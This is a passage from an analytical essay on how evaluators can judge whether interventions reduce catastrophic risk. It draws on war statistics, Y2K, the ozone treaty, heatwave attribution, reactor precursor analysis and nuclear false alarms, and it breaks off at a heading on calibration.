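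Cunen acknowledges that the method assumes there is a change-point and will produce one even if nothing changed. The group therefore also estimated the size of the change, because an estimate that could easily be zero would have been a sign that the change-point might not be real. She describes their result as a way of generating hypotheses. Fagan, Knight and MacKay (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a different method and also identified 1950. But Spagat and colleagues report that Fagan's group found evidence for a change in 1910 too, and possibly for others in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. If the risk of war has shifted that often, the most recent shift may not last either.

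Spagat and colleagues argue that the data are at fault. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Correlates of War list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, and the Napoleonic Wars, which ended before the list begins. Most of the missing wars are from the nineteenth century, so the list makes the past look more peaceful than it was.

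They used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which has no such requirement. Up to 1950, about 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but 49 did. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. For wars above the median size of 4,178 soldiers killed, about 40 would have begun at the old rate, and 28 did. A count that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

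Clauset's critics found no good evidence of a fall for the largest quarter of wars, but they calculated that their test was very unlikely to detect one. Even for wars above the median size, it would detect a true 30% fall less than half the time. Clauset and his critics therefore largely agree that the data on the biggest wars are too sparse to show whether the risk fell. He emphasises that this peace could have occurred without any change in the risk, while they stress that it is also consistent with a more peaceful world.

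Most of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. Clauset counted large wars, Nygård and colleagues compared the sizes of wars of all kinds, and the strongest result from Spagat and colleagues concerns how often wars begin. The additional wars in Project Mars include many that European powers fought to win or keep colonies. Those wars became rare partly because the empires ended, so their decline is weak evidence about the risk of a third world war.

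There is some reason to think, though, that having fewer ordinary wars lowers the risk of a catastrophic one. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how the fighting changes from year to year within a war. A war was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier in the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor, except that very large civil wars tended to subside. The largest wars mostly became large by escalating. If so, when fewer wars begin, fewer have the chance to grow into a catastrophe, unless the wars that no longer begin are mostly of a kind that would have stayed small. The paper also describes claims of a lasting post-war trend as still controversial.

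Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Spagat and colleagues find much stronger evidence of a decline when they do, even for very large wars, and argue that this measure approximates a random person's risk of dying in battle. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast over 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Both points seem partly right. Someone concerned with human extinction has a reason to look at the share of humanity that a war kills, but that share could fall solely because the population grew.

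### Which cause deserves the credit

Even if everyone agreed that the risk of great wars fell around 1950, they would still have to decide what lowered it. Spagat and colleagues cite historians who think the Korean War taught leaders that they could keep a war limited, and that trying to overturn the status quo by force was dangerous. They also list decolonisation, United Nations peacekeeping, less brutal methods of fighting and the end of the Cold War. Clauset lists the spread of democracy, peacetime alliances, trade and international organisations. Nuclear weapons may also have frightened governments into caution, while making the worst possible war much worse.

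Many of these changes overlapped, so comparing the periods before and after 1950 can't separate their effects. Medicine has also improved, so some soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive. Spagat and colleagues count this as part of the decline, but it would lower the death toll even if governments were as ready to fight as ever.

An evaluator can learn more about a cause that was present in some places and absent in others. Peacekeepers went to some countries after a civil war and not to others, so the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna could compare the two groups. Spagat and colleagues find her case that peacekeeping works convincing, but her comparison can't show that peacekeeping prevented a war between superpowers.

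### Countries that did little about the Y2K bug

The Y2K bug arose because early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems risked treating the year 2000 as 1900. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites estimates that repairs cost 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia and as much as 500 billion US dollars worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but because of the preparedness paradox, that alone does not show whether the repairs prevented a disaster. However, countries had prepared to very different degrees, so an evaluator can compare them.

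Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the Y2K danger beforehand, argues that most of the money spent on preventing it was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on its critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Eastern Europe did almost nothing to prepare. None of these places had serious failures that anyone noticed. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* made the same observation about Russia, China and small African nations.

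This comparison works only if the countries that did little were in about as much danger as those that did a lot. Defenders of the repairs replied that the countries that did little depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He adds that the bug should have been worst in places that still relied on old machines and programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

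The comparison between countries also depends on why some spent more than others. If they spent more because they were in more danger, a good outcome in the countries that spent little would not be evidence that the extra spending was unnecessary. But Quiggin thinks English-speaking countries spent heavily because alarm spread easily among people who shared a language, and because their courts were likely to punish any organisation that had ignored a known risk. Neither reason has much to do with how many faulty dates were in a country's computers, so if he is right, the comparison is fairer than it first appears.

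Comparisons between organisations are less fair. A hospital or bank that could not tolerate a failure had more reason to pay for repairs than a shop did. Several readers who had worked on the repairs objected to Quiggin's account in *Y2K*, an essay published 25 years after the event. One had written software for medical laboratories. His team found faults that would have affected a company that ran tests for millions of patients in Queensland, where a breakdown would have left a backlog of urgent and perishable samples. Quiggin replied that he had never doubted the need to repair such systems, but objected to treating everything else the same way. For example, he had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and was advised to check whether its microwave ovens were compliant.

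For everything else, Quiggin would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only once they appear. His best evidence is the experience of small firms. The United States had over 23 million of them, and surveys had found many unprepared. The final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, explained the lack of reported failures among them by saying that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults before the New Year and had mostly repaired them without the public noticing. Quiggin points out that this explanation implies fix on failure worked.

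### What late starters gained from everyone else's repairs

The countries that did little may also have benefited from the work of others. A software company that had corrected a program for its American customers could send the same version to Italy. Countries that started later could also learn from others which equipment to check and which to ignore. The comparison would then understate the effect of the repairs, as a bed net trial does when the nets also protect neighbouring villages.

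Quiggin replies that if safety depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, as people had claimed, checks in America could have done little for devices in Italy. He adds that if Italy could safely rely on the work of others, Australia could have too.

His first reply is fairly strong for custom-made systems and weak for mass-produced software. The second shows that he and his opponents are partly talking about different counterfactuals. Italy provides good evidence about what would have happened if Australia had done less and everyone else had carried on, which is what matters for deciding how much Australia should have spent. Whether the worldwide repairs averted a disaster depends on what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, and no country experienced that. Australia could have done as little as Italy, but if every country had waited for others to make repairs,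 there would have been none to copy.

An evaluator must also be able to count failures equally well in every place compared. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Robert Bennett, the US senator who chaired a special committee on the problem, as saying that there were more failures abroad than the press had reported, because many people were too embarrassed to mention them. People could hide a wrong invoice or a stalled assembly line, but hardly a national power cut. The comparison is therefore much better evidence against a general collapse than against a large number of small losses.

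The official reviews do little to settle the matter. The final report of Bennett's committee, *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000), is subtitled "Crisis Averted". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) aimed to document what it called a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation, and invited the national coordinators who had led the work to review its draft, along with four independent reviewers. Australia's official report was 17 pages long. Quiggin mainly criticizes the Australian and American reports for not comparing costs with benefits.

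Quiggin also made a before-and-after argument. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the next year. Since nobody reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without more repairs. But a year with no critical failures is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number as high as three. In that case, five or six more would be expected among the remaining 65% of failures. By late 1999 people therefore had better reason to dismiss the end of civilisation than a few serious accidents.

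The comparison is good evidence that a country like Australia could have spent far less with little additional harm. The comparison was possible because Y2K consisted largely of separate risks that happened to share a date, so a payroll system in Milan could fail while one in Sydney kept running.

### The world that the Montreal Protocol avoided

Everyone on Earth depends on the same ozone layer, so no country can serve as a comparison. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages plants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments agreed to limit these gases in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later tightened the limits until production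 had largely stopped.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman, Douglass and colleagues (2009) used a model of atmospheric chemistry, radiation and winds to simulate a world in which nobody ever regulated these gases and production grew by 3% a year. In this "world avoided", global ozone is 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Severe ozone loss over the poles lasts all year instead of returning each spring. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

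Later, Chipperfield, Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, combined the real weather of recent years with the chlorine levels of a world without the treaty. They found that a deep ozone hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011, and that the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. The comparison is close to ideal because using the real weather means the two worlds differ in little besides chlorine.

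Scientists cannot observe the world avoided, but they can test the model that produced it. They have measured the chemical reactions in laboratories, they know how much chlorine is in the air, and satellites and ground stations measure ozone at many places every day. Given the real emissions, the model has to reproduce the real ozone hole, including its timing and shape, and predict its recovery. Solomon, Ivy, Kinnison and colleagues (2016) reported in *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer* that September ozone over the Antarctic had increased since 2000, that the hole had shrunk, and that ozone at different heights had changed as models had led them to expect. A volcanic eruption in 2015 produced an unusually large hole that October, which the researchers could also account for.

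These tests support the model's chemistry better than its assumption of 3% growth, which is a guess about human behavior. The United States had already banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and other governments might have acted alone once the ozone hole alarmed them. The model estimates the damage CFCs would have done without any limits. The share of that damage the Montreal Protocol prevented depends on what governments and companies would have done without it, which ozone measurements cannot show. Still, scattered national bans seem unlikely to have stopped nearly all production so quickly.

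The model's estimates also become less certain the further they go from observed conditions. The simulated world differs moderately from the real one by 2013, but by 2065 it has lost two thirds of its ozone, a loss no instrument has recorded. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper, Huntingford and colleagues (2021) extended the reasoning to plants and estimated that the extra radiation would have harmed them enough to add 0.5 to 1.0 °C to global warming by the end of the century. That estimate depends on the ozone forecast and on how plants would respond to radiation far outside their normal range.

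### Heatwaves with and without human emissions

Climate scientists use models to answer whether a particular event would have happened anyway. In the summer of 2003, a heatwave killed tens of thousands of people in Europe. *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) simulated the climate with and without human influence, and concluded that this influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot.

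Hannart, Pearl, Otto and colleagues (2016) used this heatwave as an example in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*. They took its probability in any one year to be about 1 in 1,250 without human emissions and 1 in 125 with them. On the assumption that emissions never prevent a heatwave, the probability of necessity is:

1 − 0.0008 / 0.008 = 90%

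So there is a 90% probability that the heatwave would not have happened without the emissions. They also calculated the probability of sufficiency, which concerns a year with neither the emissions nor the heatwave. It is the probability that adding the emissions would have produced a heatwave:

(0.008 − 0.0008) / (1 − 0.0008) ≈ 0.7%

Emissions were therefore very probably a necessary cause of the heatwave and almost certainly not a sufficient one. Credit for preventing a heatwave is again harder to assign than blame for causing one. If people had prevented the emissions and the summer of 2003 had been mild, the probability that their action had prevented a heatwave that year would be the same 0.7%.

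The 90% depends heavily on the smaller of the two probabilities. Reliable temperature records cover far less than 1,250 years, so researchers must use a model to estimate how often such a summer would occur naturally. If the true natural probability were 1 in 250, the probability of necessity would fall from 90% to 50%.

Researchers can still check much of what goes into the calculation. A model that includes both natural and human influences should match the observed rise in temperature, and its summers should vary from year to year about as much as real ones. Milder heatwaves are common enough that researchers can compare their predicted and observed frequency. Continued warming also lets them test the predictions. Christidis, Jones and Stott (2015) returned to the question in *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave*. They found that summers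 in the region they studied had warmed by a further 0.81 °C, and that very hot summers that would have come twice a century in the early 2000s had become likely twice a decade.

### Why a model of human extinction is harder to check

The models of ozone and heatwaves work because people can observe the same process many times at lower intensity. Researchers can check their models of the ozone hole against new measurements every spring, and their climate models every summer. The results are also quantities, such as the amount of ozone over a station on a given day, so researchers can detect an error of a tenth. Extinction, by contrast, either happens or doesn't, and a model that puts its probability at 1% fits humanity's survival almost as well as one that puts it at 0.01%.

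To simulate a world without a particular treaty on nuclear weapons, a researcher would have to estimate how many weapons each country would have built, how often a crisis would have led to war, how many cities would have burned, how much smoke would have risen, how far harvests would have fallen, and whether any group of survivors could have lasted and rebuilt. She can partly check the effects of smoke on the climate against large volcanic eruptions and forest fires, and the effects on harvests against cold years. But no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so she has no example of how one starts, and no modern society has ever had to rebuild after a global collapse.

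A good model of the smoke, in the middle of this chain, does not make up for guesses at either end. To get the probability of extinction, she has to multiply the probabilities of the steps. If she knows the probability that survivors would die out only to within a factor of 100, she knows the probability of extinction no better than that. The treaty's effect is the difference between two such products, one with the treaty and one without. Its sign may be fairly clear if the treaty plainly made war less likely and did nothing else, but its size will be as uncertain as the least certain step.

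Asteroids are an exception up to the moment of impact, because astronomers can calculate an undisturbed orbit as reliably as they did for DART. If a spacecraft ever deflects a large asteroid from a certain collision, astronomers will be able to say with great confidence that it would otherwise have hit the Earth, but they will know much less about whether anyone would have survived.

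## Near misses and the measurable steps towards a catastrophe

A catastrophe usually happens only when several things go wrong at once, and each of them happens more often than all of them together. An evaluator who can't count catastrophes may still be able to measure how often each step happens and multiply the probabilities.

Imagine a factory with a tank of hot liquid that overheats about once in 50 years. A relief valve should then open and let off the pressure, but the valve jams in 10% of tests. If it jams while the tank is overheating, the tank bursts half the time. The probability of a burst in any one year is therefore:

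0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.001

A yearly probability of 0.001 gives a 50-year risk of 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. The factory then buys a new valve that jams in only 1% of tests. The yearly probability falls to 0.0001 and the 50-year risk to about 0.5%.

To confirm this by watching tanks, the evaluator would need about 210 tanks with each kind of valve, and she would have to watch them for 50 years. (This is the same formula that called for 13,500 dams in each group.) Testing the valves is far quicker:

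7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0099) / 0.09² ≈ 97 tests of each kind

She should expect about ten jams with the old valve and one with the new, and a technician could finish the work in a few days.

She learns more from the tests about the ratio between the two risks than about their size. If the tank actually overheats only once in 500 years, the new valve still makes a burst about ten times less likely, but the risk falls only from 0.5% to 0.05%. The reduction is then about a tenth as large, and so is the expected number of lives saved. To estimate how much good the valve does, she also needs to know how often tanks overheat and how often a jam leads to a burst.

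Safety engineers draw such calculations as fault trees. They start from the failure and work backwards, using an "and" gate where several things must happen together and an "or" gate where any one is enough. Beard and colleagues note that researchers have applied the technique to nuclear war as well as to machinery, and that it also shows where a preventive step could break the path.

### What the valve tests take for granted

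The fall from 4.9% to 0.5% holds only if valves behave in an emergency as they do in tests, overheating and jamming have no common cause, and the tank cannot burst in any other way. The table gives the 50-year risk if one of these assumptions fails. All the numbers are invented.

| What is really true | Risk with the old valve | Risk with the new valve |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 4.9% | 0.5% |
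| The new valve jams 8% of the time when it is hot | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| One overheating in ten comes from sludge that also jams any valve | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Corrosion also bursts one tank in 1,000 every year | 9.5% | 5.4% |

The technician who tests cold, clean valves on a bench would get the same results in every row.

Sludge does so much damage because it makes the steps dependent. The new valve jams 1% of the time in tests, but it would jam in nearly 11% of real overheatings, because the sludge that blocks the cooling pipes also blocks the valve. Multiplying the frequencies of the two faults is correct only if one fault doesn't make the other more likely. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for such cases. These are diagrams in which every event has a probability for each combination of its causes, so a modeller can include sludge as a cause of both faults. But the modeller has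 to know about the sludge first, and the network requires many more numbers than the fault tree.

Even with corrosion, the new valve lowers the risk by about four percentage points, so the factory would be nearly right if it claimed that reduction. It would be wrong by a factor of ten if it claimed that only 0.5% of risk remains.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An evaluator can't list every mistake in a calculation, but she can allow for the possibility that it contains one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader wants is:

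P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so her estimate of the risk should be about 1,000 times the report's. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

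The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can occur in the background theory, the model or the calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

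The figure of one in 1,000 for P(X | not A) is much less well supported. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody really knows what value to give this term. Their revised figure of one in a million therefore illustrates how far an estimate might move, and a reader who has other grounds for thinking catastrophe very unlikely can reasonably revise their estimate by less.

For an intervention, the evaluator has to apply the formula twice, once without the intervention and once with it. If the intervention doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, subtracting one result from the other gives:

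p0 − p1 = P(A) × (claimed reduction) + P(not A) × (reduction if the argument is flawed)

The tank survives this test. If there is a 5% chance that the valve tests are misleading, and the new valve is no better than the old one in that case, the expected reduction is 95% of 4.4 percentage points, or 4.2. A very small claimed reduction may not survive. Suppose a programme claims to lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and if it is, the programme raises the risk by one in 1,000:

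0.99 × 0.000001 − 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ −0.000009

The programme's net harm would then be about nine times the good it promised. The possibility of error outweighs a claimed reduction in risk whenever the probability of a flaw, multiplied by the expected change in risk if there is one, is larger than the claimed reduction.

The programme's defenders could answer that a flaw in their reasoning might just as easily hide a benefit as a harm. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. If hidden harms and benefits balance, the programme's expected reduction stays close to one in a million, although nobody could be confident that it lowered the risk. This defence doesn't work for claims about the remaining risk, because when someone says that a danger has fallen to one in a billion, almost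 any mistake will mean that it is higher.

### A collider and its safety report

Ord and colleagues tested their reasoning on particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, physicists considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One group argued from cosmic rays, which produce similar collisions in space. If dangerous strangelets formed easily, they would end up inside stars and make the stars explode more often than astronomers observe. The group concluded that the risk was at most two in a billion for each year of operation.

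The argument takes about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the probability of at least one error would be 0.3%. An error would not by itself destroy the Earth, but to keep the probability of both an error and a disaster below two in a billion, the probability of disaster given an error would have to be less than about one in 1.5 million. Such a low figure might be defensible. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing, and those arguments don't depend on the cosmic rays.

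Kent mainly objects to how the physicists interpreted their own numbers. The same group wrote that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but the limit was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. A second group had said that limits as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the description after Kent objected. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper. The episode shows that competent people can make elementary mistakes in an important safety argument, though it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

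Ord and colleagues give a different example of a flaw, the failure to correct for the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, the correction itself is a mistake.

Independent arguments are the best protection. The safety case for the later Large Hadron Collider had three. Physicists expected any tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments were fully independent and each had a 1% chance of failure, all three would fail one time in a million. These share some physics, so the chance that all three fail must be higher, but it should still be well below 1%.

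Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a method predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. Nuclear regulators have collected the data for such a check since around 1980.

### Precursors at nuclear reactors

In 1978 a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study precursors, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe. The next year a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

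The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report unusual events, and reviewers discard about 85% of the reports as unimportant. For each remaining report, analysts enter what went wrong into a computer model of that plant and let everything else fail with its usual probability. If an event such as a power cut started a possible accident, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If a safety system was out of order but was not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

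An event with a result of at least one in a million generally counts as a precursor. It is an "important" precursor if the result is at least one in 10,000 and a "significant" one if it is at least one in 1,000. For events that could start an accident, the NRC sets a higher minimum at some plants so that routine shutdowns don't fill the list.

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list is dated February 2002 and concerns the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for six to eight years, and had corroded a hole in the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Over about 106 square centimetres, only a thin stainless steel lining held in the pressure. Later that year the operator found two more faults. After a large leak, debris could have blocked the sump that supplies water to the emergency pumps, and it could also have wrecked the high-pressure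 pumps.

The lining held, but the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) concluded that the three faults together had raised the probability of core damage by 0.6% over a year. Most of this came from one path:

- a large leak opens during the year: 3%
- debris then blocks the sump: 20%
- nothing restores the cooling: 80%
- all three together: 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5%

The faults were much more dangerous together than separately. The NRC put the risk from the damaged lid alone at somewhat more than one in 10,000, and from the debris in the sump alone at a few in a million. The damaged lid mattered so much because the equipment for surviving a leak was also faulty.

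Analysts derived the 3% from experts' judgements about how large the hole might have been and how fast it was growing, because there is no set of reactors with holes in their lids from which to measure a frequency. Depending on the assumptions about the sump, the total ranged from a few tenths of a percent to several percent. That range is still much narrower than the evaluator's range for human extinction, and every figure in it is high enough to make the event significant.

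Davis-Besse is also an example of a missing path. Before 2002, engineers had worried mainly that a cracked nozzle might shoot out of the lid, not that acid would eat the lid away. The plant's model put the normal probability of a large leak at five in a million per year, and the hole made it about 6,000 times as high. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* states that the regulator would have shut the plant down if it had known about the hole.

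Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, if one reactor-year in 5,000 contains a hidden fault this bad, such faults add 0.0002 × 0.03, or six in a million, to the average yearly probability of a large leak. That more than doubles the model's figure. At that rate, the United States, with about 100 reactors, would have one such reactor-year every half-century, and it has already had at least one.

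### What the precursor counts can detect

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The yearly rate showed no significant trend over that decade, for all precursors or for the important ones. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common recently. They caused 16 precursors in three years, matching the record set in 1990 to 1992. No event in 2024 came close to being a significant precursor. For fiscal 2025, the NRC found no event at a commercial reactor that met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, a category that includes significant precursors.

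The NRC takes the lack of an upward trend as a sign that its oversight and the industry's own efforts still work, but the evidence for this is limited. Suppose a regulator introduced a new safety rule after a decade with 74 precursors. The rate would have to fall to about 43 per decade for a comparison with the next decade to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Counting precursors is still much better than counting damaged cores, because American commercial reactors had no core damage in the decade with 74 precursors.

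A count also treats all precursors alike. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk in the NRC's calculation, and both began when a plant lost its outside power supply. A rule that eliminated the other 72 would cut the count by 97% but remove only about a third of the risk. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that weights each precursor by its probability of core damage. But this index depends mostly on two events in ten years, so it has the same problem of small numbers that precursors were meant to solve.

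Both measures depend on what people look for. Inspectors identified about half of the decade's precursors when they found a serious failing by the operator, so more thorough inspections could raise the count even at a plant that was getting safer. Most of the plant models also leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately.

### Close calls with nuclear war

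NRC analysts can estimate the probability that a broken generator will lead to a disaster because engineers have tested many generators, pumps and valves. In other fields, too, a near miss is most useful when we know what proportion of near misses become disasters.

Beard and colleagues describe an example from the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, a century of records will most likely contain no impact, and someone who looked only at impacts would underestimate the danger. Astronomers can also count close passes. A target ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area so, ignoring gravity, about 40 asteroids should pass through it in a century, and on average one in 100 of those should hit the Earth. The usual error on a count of 40 is about six, so astronomers can estimate the yearly probability of an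 impact as 0.4%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points.

No such proportion is available for nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Some analysts regard the episode as proof that the safeguards were fragile, since a more obedient officer might have reported the warning as a real attack to leaders who had only minutes to respond. Others reply that the safeguards worked, because the Soviet Union had assigned a person to catch such errors and several other people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile.

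More examples do not settle the matter, as a simple calculation shows. The yearly risk of a launch by this route is the number of alarms a year multiplied by the probability that an alarm leads to a launch. Suppose an analyst knows of n serious alarms in 40 years, none of which led to a launch, and that she initially considered every value of that probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. She should then estimate the probability of a launch per alarm as 1 / (n + 2).

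| Alarms in 40 years | Alarms a year | Estimated probability of launch per alarm | Estimated risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Each newly discovered alarm that didn't lead to a launch makes alarms seem more common and the safeguards more reliable. If an analyst is unsure how reliable the safeguards are, going from one known alarm to ten raises her estimate of the yearly risk considerably, but going from ten to 100 hardly changes it. An analyst who is already sure that only one alarm in 1,000 would lead to a launch will raise her estimate tenfold when the number of known alarms rises tenfold, because the extra alarms barely affect her view of the safeguards. Two people can therefore read the same declassified files and disagree about how worried to be because they started with different beliefs about the safeguards.

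The table also gives the alarms equal weight, although some were more serious than others. To correct for this, an analyst would have to reconstruct each case and count the independent checks that remained when it ended, as the NRC does for a reactor. But there are no test results for those checks. For example, nobody has given 97 officers a convincing report of an attack, without telling them it was an exercise, to see how many would pass it on.

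The engineer Martin Hellman split the path to nuclear war into four steps and multiplied their probabilities to estimate the risk of a war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Beard and colleagues criticise him for choosing his evidence so as not to seem alarmist, which he acknowledged doing. A deliberately low estimate could be useful as a minimum, but only if the probability given to each step is more likely to be too low than too high. That is hard to check for the later steps because they have never happened.

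These difficulties also affect the evaluation of safeguards. Suppose a new satellite cuts the number of false alarms from 20 a decade to ten, which military engineers can verify. This doesn't necessarily halve the risk of accidental war, because officers who see fewer false alarms may trust each one more. If the probability of a launch per alarm rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the risk is unchanged. The factory's tank doesn't have this problem, because fitting a better valve doesn't make the tank overheat more often.

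### Finding new pathogens early

Many projects to reduce existential risk work on a step that comes long before any near miss, and they also produce results that people can check. Some biosecurity projects, for example, try to spot new pandemics early by sequencing the genetic material in samples such as sewage. The researchers can test whether the method detects viruses, even though they can't test whether they've prevented human extinction.

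Researchers can measure, for example, how much of a virus turns up in the data when a known share of the population is infected, and which way of preparing samples picks up the most human viruses. They can also imitate an unknown pathogen by removing everything about influenza from the detection method's reference data. If the method still flags influenza as suspicious, it has some ability to find viruses that nobody has described.

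Researchers can use such laboratory results to estimate how much sooner a warning would come. Suppose a new method detects a virus when one person in 1,000 is infected, while the old method needed one in 100. If infections double every week, they take 3.3 weeks to grow tenfold, so the new method gives the warning about 23 days sooner. If they double every three days, the warning comes only ten days sooner. Researchers can check this part of the reasoning against ordinary epidemics of influenza or COVID-19.

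Sceptics object that the measurements stop well short of the risk that the project exists to reduce. To get from 23 days to a lower probability of extinction, the evaluator needs to know how likely a pandemic that could kill everyone is, whether this system would be the first to notice it, and how often a few extra weeks would save humanity. Suppose that the answers are 1% for this century, 30% and 10%:

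0.01 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points

If the extra weeks would save humanity only one time in 1,000, the reduction is 100 times smaller, but the laboratory results would be the same. Unlike the valve tests, these results don't even give her the ratio between the risk with the project and the risk without it. In the simple version of the tank example, every burst required a jammed valve, so a valve that jammed a tenth as often cut the risk to about a tenth. But a pandemic can kill people whether or not anyone has detected it, and detection helps only if somebody acts on it successfully.

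People can disagree even about the earlier links. Some virologists make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them, and critics worry that one could escape and start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the probability of such a pandemic using a simple chain that begins with a laboratory worker becoming infected. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research, used the same model, but according to Beard and colleagues, his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. The evidence for this chain is much better than for most paths to extinction, because laboratory infections have happened many times and people keep records of them.

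The objection is strongest when an evaluator compares a detection project with a treaty or a bed net, because that comparison depends on every link in the chain. It is weaker when the tests are used to choose between two detection methods, because the untested links are nearly the same for both and mostly cancel out. The tests can also show that a project is failing. A method that misses known viruses in sewage will not give early warning of a new one, however good the rest of the plan is. Finding them all is one step of several, and for the later steps an evaluator has no measurements and has to rely on somebody's judgement.

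## Expert estimates of a change in risk

When an evaluator can't measure a risk, she can ask well-informed people how likely the catastrophe is and how much a project reduces that probability. She then needs to know how small a change their judgement can detect. Imprecise estimates can't reveal a tiny reduction in risk, just as a bathroom scale accurate to the nearest kilogram can't show that somebody has lost ten grams.

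### Calibration and scoring rules

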